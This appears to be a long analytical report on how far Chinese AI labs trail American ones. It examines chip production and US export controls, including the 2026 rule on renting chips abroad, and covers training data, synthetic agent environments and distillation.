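People who underestimated China often assumed that its chip supply limited what its laboratories could build. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Chinese executives said that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. If a Chinese laboratory had a tenth of its American rival's compute, never got another chip, and made its training 2.5 times as efficient every year, as Moonshot says it did, it would need about two and a half years to do what its rival can do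 today (2.5^2.5 ≈ 10). With a hundredth of the compute, it would need about five years.

Those are close to the lags forecasters used to give. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes a time when China was up to five years behind. The real lag is now a fraction of either figure, so a calculation based on chip counts must leave out a major factor, even if it assumes fast gains in efficiency.

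A count of the chips inside China leaves out those that Chinese companies use abroad. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says these companies can easily rent GPUs outside China, though he also credits Moonshot's small team and strong research with making up for much of its chip shortage. A count also doesn't show how the chips are used. Interconnects points out that Chinese laboratories long had fewer users to serve, so more of their compute could go to training. In the earlier example of a firm with 10,000 chips, how the firm divided its compute made a fourfold difference to research.

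Catching up also costs less than leading, because American laboratories pay for failed ideas as well as successful ones, and a follower can skip many of the failures, as R1 showed. Distillation can cut the cost further, and forecasts based on chips alone left it out.

After DeepSeek, some observers went to the other extreme and attributed Chinese progress almost entirely to distillation. But Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that distillation alone could not explain the results of Moonshot's K3, and according to Interconnects it played a small part at most. Both assessments were based on the finished model, without access to Moonshot's training data.

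The overestimates of 2017 to 2020 came instead from treating inputs as a measure of progress. A country can have plenty of plans, papers and patents without building the best systems. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, criticises "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?", a report by Schmidt and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, for dwelling on China's growing strength in research and development. Some of these warnings were also arguments for policy. Schmidt wanted Washington to spend more on research, and a forecast of Chinese leadership helped to make the case.

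In 2024 and 2026, forecasters overestimated Chinese progress because they assumed that the smaller gap after a new release would last. The lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one, as long as American companies keep improving. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3. If K3 was four months behind on its first day, it was more than seven months behind the day before K3.1 Pro came out. Measuring only on release days therefore makes the gap look too small, and measuring just before a release makes it look too large.

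### Which mistakes would people make today?

Few people now say that a shortage of chips makes a strong Chinese model impossible, but a milder version of the idea is still influential. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one with the two countries roughly even, and recommended tighter limits on Chinese access to chips. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven of its assumptions, starting with the idea that transformative AI will arrive within two years. A lead that chips can protect for two years may decide a race that short, but a longer race gives Chinese developers more time to find ways around the shortage.

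Chips still matter, although analysts said when K3 came out that it showed the limits of the controls, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying compute cannot preserve a lead, citing a gap that shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. But the government testers found a longer gap in 2026. America has also kept its lead through every Chinese surprise so far, which suggests that its much larger computing power makes a difference.

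Forecasters underrated efficiency for years and may now overrate it. A 2.5-fold gain helps Moonshot catch up only if its rivals do not make similar gains, and methods spread quickly. Interconnects traces one of K3's new components to academic work from late 2024 and notes that Alibaba's latest models and Olmo Hybrid, an American model, use related designs. An American company can adopt such a method and run it on far more chips.

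The role of distillation should become clearer if American companies manage to stop it. Tom's Hardware's forecast that the gap would then reach nine months assumes that distillation matters a good deal. If Bakker and Interconnects are right about K3, stopping distillation should have a smaller effect, at least on Moonshot.

The mistake most likely to recur is judging the race by a single release, because a new model gets the most attention on the day its position looks best. The claim that K3.1 Pro had matched a closed American model within 93 days may already be an example.

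At AGI-Next, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that one speaker called even that "highly optimistic". Lin's forecast was more useful than most of those in the table because it gave a probability and a deadline. He did not say which test would settle it, which could become a problem because six months later K3 was first in the world at building web pages but well behind at hacking.

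## How far do chips hold China back?

Chinese developers have enough chips to train strong models, but not enough to train the largest ones, run many experiments and serve all their users at once. Huawei's next AI chip will perform about half as many calculations per second as an Nvidia chip from 2022, and about a seventeenth as many as Nvidia's newest. Chinese companies have therefore relied on Nvidia chips, many of them in rented data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States moved to cut off that source.

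### From wafer to working chip

Chips are made on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines use light to project the circuit pattern onto each wafer, one layer at a time. Finer patterns fit more transistors (tiny switches) into the same area, and the finest need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. By the end of 2025, Chinese engineers were testing their own prototype, but it had not yet made a working chip.

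SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors with older lithography machines. It can still produce fine patterns by splitting one layer across several exposures. Each exposure takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. Each exposure also has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so more chips have defects and the yield, the share of chips that work, is lower.

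A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. It mounts one or more dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The finished chip also needs software, and most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is newer, and developers have to rewrite much of their code to use it.

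The scarcest of these inputs limits Huawei's total output, and that is probably memory, though the public evidence is thin. Foreign companies supplied China's high-bandwidth memory until American controls cut off most of it in December 2024. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that memory had become a tighter limit than the supply of wafers from SMIC. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will use HiZQ 2.0, memory that Huawei designed itself. This may mean the shortage is easing, or only that Huawei had no alternative.

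### Huawei's next chip against Nvidia's newest

Chipmakers measure speed in operations per second, and a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so a fair comparison has to use the same format for both chips. Nvidia quotes Rubin's speed for 4-bit numbers, so the first row uses 4 bits for both. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware.

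| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 17.5 times |
| Memory capacity | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 19 to 22 terabytes a second | about 5 times |

Nvidia also gives a figure of 50 petaflops for inference, which would make its advantage 25 times.

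Training depends most on arithmetic speed, but inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each new token. DeepSeek's V4 has 49 billion active parameters, which take up 49 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The 950DT can read that much from memory about 80 times a second, and Rubin about 400 times. These are not actual speeds, because real systems split a model across many chips and serve many users with each read, but they show why Huawei's disadvantage in inference can be closer to fivefold than 17-fold.

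Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, shown in Shanghai in July 2025, joins 384 of its older 910C chips. It beat Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 on some measures, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. But it needed more than five times as many chips, which is a serious drawback because China is short of them.

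### How many chips can China make?

The number of processors a country can make, if it has enough memory for them, is:

processors = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

SMIC publishes neither the number of wafers it uses for AI chips nor its yield on them. One way to get a sense of scale is to work back from the plan that Chan described to Congress, in which Huawei and Cambricon would together make about 1.25 million processors in 2026. The other inputs here are assumptions:

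- A die of 660 square millimetres fits on a wafer about 80 times, after subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge.
- At a yield of 40 per cent, 32 of those 80 dies work.
- With two dies in each processor, as in the 910C, one wafer is enough for 16 processors.
- The plan would then need about 78,000 wafers a year, or 6,500 a month.

The next table shows how many processors the same 78,000 wafers would produce at other yields, and the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, counting every processor as a Huawei 950DT. The H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, does just under 2 petaflops at 8-bit precision and the 950DT does 1, so two 950DTs provide roughly the computing power of one H100.

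| Yield | Processors a year | Equivalent in H100s | Equivalent in Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 620,000 | 315,000 | 36,000 |
| 40 per cent | 1,250,000 | 630,000 | 71,000 |
| 60 per cent | 1,870,000 | 945,000 | 107,000 |

Yield alone changes the result by a factor of three, which helps explain why outside estimates of Chinese production can differ so much. But a better yield raises production only if there is enough memory for the extra processors. With memory for 600,000 processors, Huawei and Cambricon would make about 600,000 at any of these yields.

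The figure in the middle row is equivalent to about 280,000 of Nvidia's B200s, the generation before Rubin. Chan told Congress that individual American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of powerful chips, so the two Chinese companies' planned output for a year might fill one or two of them.

### Training on Huawei chips

Chinese chips already run large models for the public. Zhipu serves GLM-5.3-Flash from a cluster of more than 100,000 of them. Training a frontier model on these chips is much harder, because thousands of them have to work on one job for weeks and exchange results constantly. A chip failure during training may force the whole run to restart from the last saved copy, while a failure when answering questions makes one machine's users wait or try again.

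Failures rise with cluster size. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have five or six failures a day, and a cluster of 100,000 will have about 55. Because Huawei's chips are slower, a developer needs more of them for the same run, which brings more failures and more traffic between chips.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training, while keeping Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek has since been moving its software libraries from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Without that work, engineers can't easily tell whether the chip or the code caused a slow or failed run.

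The data centre that DeepSeek plans in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators, would be a much larger test. If those chips match the 950DT, they can do as much arithmetic as about 80,000 H100s. V4's final training run took roughly 450,000 chip-days on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, so the new centre could repeat it in under six days, or in 11 or 12 at half the efficiency. On those figures, DeepSeek would have ample computing power for a run of that size, and the main uncertainty is whether the system can work reliably for long enough.

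In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding that out. Chan says in the same article that the real benchmark will be how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the American export rules. It has changed them repeatedly since 2022, usually to close a gap in the previous version:

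- **October 2022.** BIS restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking tools to China, and limited what American citizens and companies could do to help, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).
- **October 2023.** It extended the controls to less powerful chips and to more countries, because Chinese companies were obtaining chips through third countries. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) gave China's military modernisation as the reason.
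- **December 2024.** It added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and put 140 more names on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) said openly that the aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips.
- **January to May 2025.** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.
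- **April to July 2025.** The Trump administration restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then allowed it again.
- **December 2025.** It allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, for a 25 per cent fee.
- **November 2026.** BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

The controls on tools also apply to foreign companies. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking tools containing any chip of American origin, and that BIS presumes all foreign chipmaking tools contain one. For most tools, though, the rule restricts only sales to Chinese factories that BIS has named.

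### The chips that Beijing won't let in

The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, but it is still useful for training. Reuters' *Nvidia Aims to Begin H200 Chip Shipments to China by Mid-February* (2025) reports that it is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia hoped to start by delivering 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock. Beijing had not approved any purchases at that point, and officials were considering a rule that would require H200 buyers to also buy a set proportion of Chinese chips.

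Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by early 2026, but Beijing still limits imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each in the previous few months. The Information had reported in July that total approvals might stay below 200,000, and that officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training and Chinese chips for inference.

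An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to almost 1.2 million 950DTs. On paper, that is nearly as much computing power as Huawei and Cambricon planned to produce in 2026. Beijing could therefore relieve much of the shortage by approving chips that have already been made. It has chosen not to, because it does not want Chinese companies to become more dependent on an American supplier.

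That choice has been expensive for the companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, around three times its price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with American rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Orders on that scale suggest that Chinese processors cannot yet meet demand even for less intensive work.

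### Smuggling

Some banned chips reach China anyway. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in the summer of 2025 that about $1 billion worth had entered the country since April. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including the founder of a server company, in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips, according to CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story*. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, a third of the recent grey-market price for H200s, those servers would contain about 67,000 chips. That is a lot for one alleged scheme, but only about a tenth of the stock in Hong Kong.

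High grey-market prices suggest that smuggled supply falls well short of demand. Smuggled chips are also less useful for the biggest training runs, because those runs need thousands of matching chips in one place and the buyer may not get support from the manufacturer.

### Renting chips abroad

Renting was safer, because until recently it seemed to be legal. A Chinese company could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on Nvidia chips and download the result, without any chip entering China. In 2023, BIS banned exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say that the ban covered renting out chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations.

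Data centres grew quickly on this basis. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he attributes a lot of this capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also one of the largest customers of American cloud providers such as Oracle.

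Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on data centres abroad, whereas other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia and supplied computing power to Chinese customers. Some analysts estimate it spent more than $4 billion on them. American investigators want to know whether any of the chips went on to China, which would have broken the export rules. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

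The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. But Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later accused the department of delay.

The case became a political crisis on 12 November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, but China denies this and no public evidence supports it. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it had not investigated her for espionage, according to *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*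 in the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper. Police there investigated false declarations about server purchases and found too little evidence against her, but the case against Megaspeed remains open.

Nvidia's board reappointed Jensen Huang on 23 November after President Trump intervened. A day later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so American companies now need a licence to sell to it, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The blacklist also covers six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

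BIS published its rule on rented chips between the resignation and the blacklisting. It described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual phrase that suggests a dispute inside the government. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the scandal had driven the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But pressure was already building in January, when the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access.

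### What the November rule does

Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS measures this as "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 scores 15,832 and the limit is 12 million, so a data centre reaches it with 758 H100s or 334 B200s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

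Repeating the final run of DeepSeek's V4 on 758 H100s would take nearly 20 months. A Chinese company can still adapt an existing model or serve customers on that many chips, but it can't train a new flagship quickly enough to be useful. Splitting the work among linked data centres doesn't get round the limit, because BIS counts their chips together. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined.

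The rule also makes chip sellers find out who their customers' customers are. A data centre has to show whether any company renting from it is under Chinese control, and if it refuses, BIS will presume the seller knew the chips were for restricted use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some American or approved companies. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories.

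BIS says some of this was already illegal. It reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as having always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. In the new rule, it tells companies that thought otherwise to report themselves. Those companies have reasonable grounds to object, because BIS had earlier said that computing services were outside its rules and had supported a new law to cover them.

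The text still has several gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter files a report, and this exemption could help companies such as ByteDance. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so it could approve many. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

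The market has reacted before that deadline. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, the Financial Times reported. Malaysia's government told the country's data-centre operators not to deal with the blacklisted companies. The region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Analysts cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect American cloud companies to take up more of Malaysia's capacity. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two governments and promised "necessary measures".

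### The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. Reuters reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article The Business Times also published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The chip rule probably did not cause the delay so far, because it took effect only in November. One source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation. Zhipu still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

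In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If outside tests confirm this, Zhipu will have made up for part of the delay with better engineering.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, because capacity inside China could not make up the loss. K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. That is the worst case, and Moonshot is already looking for more capacity in Europe. But the American limit applies there too, so larger contracts would still need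 a licence.

Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, The Information reported. At an assumed $3 an hour for each B200, that money would have paid for about 2.1 million chip-days, equivalent to 4.7 million on H100s. A complete project on the scale of DeepSeek's V4, including the research before the final run, needs about 3 million H100 chip-days by the earlier estimate. Moonshot may therefore have lost enough computing for one and a half such projects, though K4 will probably need more than V4 did.

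Longer intervals between releases would also increase the average lag. If each Moonshot flagship comes out four months behind the American leader and falls another month behind every month after that, the average lag is seven months with a release every six months and ten months with a release every twelve. Smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce this difference, but a company that trains with less computing power may also start further behind on release day, which would increase it.

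### Can cheap electricity make up the difference?

China has spare capacity on its power grid and can build data centres very quickly, as Mint points out. American companies sometimes struggle to get new sites approved at home, and Malaysian analysts expect some to build abroad for that reason. Part of China's advantage is therefore that an operator with chips can start using them sooner.

Low electricity prices matter much less. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year, including cooling, uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost around $1,050 at an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour. An H200 costs about $112,000 on the Chinese grey market. Even if a group of Chinese chips used three times as much electricity for the same work, the extra cost would be small compared with that price. Some data centres with Chinese chips reportedly receive electricity discounts of up to 50 per cent,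 which would save only a few hundred dollars per chip each year at this rate.

Plentiful electricity lets China use less energy-efficient chips, including older designs in very large clusters such as the CloudMatrix 384. But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, so it would help most if SMIC and the memory makers could produce a lot more chips of the current quality.

### Do the controls slow China down or make it independent?

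Jensen Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed. According to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent because the ban made Chinese companies buy from domestic designers and pushed Beijing to invest "aggressively" in its own supply chain. Huang had an obvious interest in making this argument, since Nvidia wanted to sell in China, but he was right that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek and Zhipu would have had much less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips if they could have bought any Nvidia chip they wanted.

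The Trump administration seems to have accepted part of this argument when it allowed sales of the H200 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials concluded that selling a chip one generation behind could slow China's drive for independence while keeping the American lead. Beijing then refused most of the chips. This suggests that the drive no longer depends on US restrictions, and that China would keep supporting Huawei even if the controls on finished chips were lifted.

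This criticism applies less to the controls on tools and memory. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, but a ban on the machines and memory they need limits how many of those customers they can supply. Huawei's low output suggests that the second ban has had the stronger effect so far. In the long run, that limit may not last, because Chinese toolmakers also gain customers who can't buy foreign machines.

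The chip shortage has also encouraged Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, as DeepSeek did in designing V3. But these gains help China catch up only until American companies adopt the same methods and use them on far more chips.

The chip shortage has been most visible to users, who complained that Moonshot's K2 ran slowly after its release in 2025. Moonshot publicly acknowledged the problem, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Publishing a model's weights is partly a way round the shortage, because foreign companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can then run the model for customers the Chinese developer couldn't serve.

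Chan expects the gap with the best American models to widen in the near term and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. This seems the most likely outcome, although the size of both effects is uncertain. The recent lag of six to eight months is a poor guide to the effect of strict controls, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad during that period. If BIS refuses most licences after February, they will have to compete without much of that supply for the first time in 2027. American companies are also making distillation harder, so no one could tell from a slowdown alone how much of it was due to chips.

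## Is training data a second bottleneck?

Training data holds Chinese developers back less than chips do, and part of their data problem comes from having too few chips. Chinese companies can use the same web text as American ones and are good at using models to write training material. They are weaker at obtaining hard problems from experts and at running the long practice sessions that teach a model to carry out tasks. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of making up some of the difference by training on its Claude models' answers.

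### Web text and content rules

Chinese pages make up about 5 per cent of Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers start from, while English pages make up more than 40 per cent. A model can learn algebra or programming from English text and use it in Chinese, which makes this gap less important. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes translating good mathematical documents from other languages into English to add variety.

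The small share does matter for Chinese law, local history and everyday speech. A lot of Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat, where other companies' crawlers can't easily reach it. This gives Tencent and ByteDance an advantage over the start-ups, to the extent that privacy rules let them use what people post.

Chinese rules also restrict training data. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to use lawful data sources. Under a 2024 technical standard, they must check each source before collecting from it and reject the whole source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes attacks on the political system. Staff must then read at least 4,000 random samples from the finished collection, and 96 per cent must pass.

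These checks take labour and probably weaken models' knowledge of politics and modern history, but they remove hardly any mathematics or code. They also require extra data, because a model has to be trained to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that DeepSeek used Claude to write such answers about dissidents and party leaders.

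### Getting more from good text

Developers everywhere are running short of good text they haven't used. Training repeatedly on the same passage helps less each time, and the model may start to memorise the wording instead of learning the facts. For K2, Moonshot had a model rewrite passages section by section, in different styles and from different points of view, then checked each new version against the original.

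Moonshot tested this on an early version of K2 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In each case the model went through the material ten times:

| Training text | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The original, ten times | 23.8 |
| One rewritten version, ten times | 27.4 |
| Ten rewritten versions, once each | 28.9 |

The five-point gain is useful but not dramatic. Moonshot rewrote each of its other large collections of factual text no more than twice, and it warns that rewriting at a larger scale could introduce invented facts. American companies publish too little about their data for a close comparison. But Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion, so Chinese developers can clearly assemble enough text for a strong base model.

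### Problems written by experts

Post-training needs hard problems whose answers can be checked by a program or graded against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. American developers buy many of these problems from specialist suppliers that hire programmers, doctors and lawyers. Chinese developers have fewer such suppliers. For K2, Moonshot had its own data team write complex instructions and rubrics, and it combined problems from experts with open datasets and questions extracted by software.

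*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an essay on the blog Interconnected, argues that the market will solve this problem. Supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, so Chinese suppliers should appear once developers are willing to pay. That is convincing for simple labelling, but it is harder to find people who can write problems that a frontier model fails, and the task gets harder with every new model. Moonshot keeps only problems of moderate difficulty, so when its model improves, many of the old problems become too easy and the company has to buy or write new ones.

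This is probably where Chinese companies are furthest behind American ones, apart from data that takes a lot of computing to make. They can fix much of the problem with money, since China has plenty of scientists and engineers to hire.

### How Moonshot taught K2 to use tools

A practice environment is a setting where a model carries out a task and receives a grade. To teach a model to handle airline bookings, for example, a developer would ideally let it practise on a real booking system, but airlines won't allow thousands of trial bookings, and real customers' records are private. Moonshot replaced most of this with simulations:

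1. It collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real software tools from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had models invent over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control.
2. It created thousands of agents by giving models different instructions and different sets of tools. Each agent received tasks, and each task came with a rubric.
3. One model played the user, with a personality and a style of speaking. A simulator played the tools, kept track of what the agent had changed, and sometimes made a tool fail.
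4. A judge model compared each attempt with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

In the airline case, a simulated traveller might ask to move a flight to Friday. The agent looks up flights and changes the booking, and the simulator records the new date. The simulator might then reject the payment. The attempt passes only if the agent tells the traveller that the payment failed and does not claim that everything is arranged.

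The process produced tens of thousands of examples for supervised fine-tuning. But a model generates the simulated airline's responses, which may differ from a real airline's, so the agent can learn habits that fail in practice. For programming, Moonshot therefore used real software projects and their tests, on a system that could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

In Moonshot's own tests, K2 scored 66.1 per cent on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer service with tools, compared with 67.6 per cent for Claude 4 Opus. Moonshot did not show how much of K2's score came from the simulated examples.

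Other Chinese developers work in a similar way. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a paper on training small agents, notes that the reports on Qwen3, LongCat, K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2 all describe synthetic data as central to reinforcement learning for agents. Chinese developers seem about equal to American ones at designing the environments for this training. But none of the five developers published its dataset or explained in detail how it was made, so outsiders can't tell which models wrote the examples.

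### How a chip shortage becomes a data shortage

Using models to write training data requires computing power for inference. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, and K2 has 32 billion active parameters. Chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so the table uses an assumed rate of only 5 per cent of the H800's peak, or about 68 million tokens per chip per day. The number and length of attempts are also assumptions.

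| Job | Tokens | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use examples: 200,000 attempts of 60,000 tokens, including the simulated user, tools and judge | 12 billion | 180 |
| Rewriting text for pre-training | 1 trillion | 15,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks: 1 million tasks, 16 attempts each, 50,000 tokens an attempt | 800 billion | 12,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, long tasks: the same, with 500,000 tokens an attempt | 8 trillion | 120,000 |
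| For comparison: K2's whole pre-training run, at 25 per cent of peak | 15.5 trillion | 140,000 |

Tool-use examples like K2's cost almost nothing to write. Any serious developer can afford practice on short tasks, but practice on long tasks costs nearly as much as pre-training the model, even before counting the computation that updates its weights. Developers also have to repeat much of this practice for each new model, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts.

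A shortage of chips should therefore hurt most in work that takes an agent hours. This matches the government testers' finding that Chinese models were far behind at rewriting whole programs and at carrying out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. But other causes, such as a lack of good long tasks to train on, could produce the same pattern.

### What the state provides

The Five-Year Plan treats high-quality data as "a factor of production", like labour or capital, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026). The AI Plus Opinions also call for better datasets and support for companies that label or synthesise data. In 2024 the National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Shenyang, as bases for the data-labelling industry.

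State-backed institutes publish text collections too. In 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released CCI3.0-HQ, a filtered set of Chinese web text of about 500 gigabytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the set holds about 170 billion characters, or roughly 100 billion tokens. That would be 0.3 per cent of the tokens DeepSeek used to train V4.

Little public evidence suggests that the leading laboratories depend on any of this. Moonshot mentions no state collection in its description of K2's pre-training text. The labelling bases look more useful for the hospital records, factory images and driving data that companies need to adapt AI to an industry. The Commission also notes that Beijing has pushed developers towards Chinese chips but has not put the same pressure on how they train their models. A company can therefore satisfy the government by using Huawei's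 chips while learning from an American model.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible next word. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, explains that people now use the word more loosely, usually for training on answers collected through a stronger model's paid service.

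An answer shows the student only the correct result and a good way to present it. The reasoning behind the answer is more useful, because it shows how to split up the problem, notice a mistake and try another approach. It also helps with problems that are too hard for the student to learn from by trial and error. If a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did, it will fail every attempt on about 98 per cent of the problems and learn nothing about correctness from them. The teacher's reasoning gives it a worked solution to each problem the teacher can solve.

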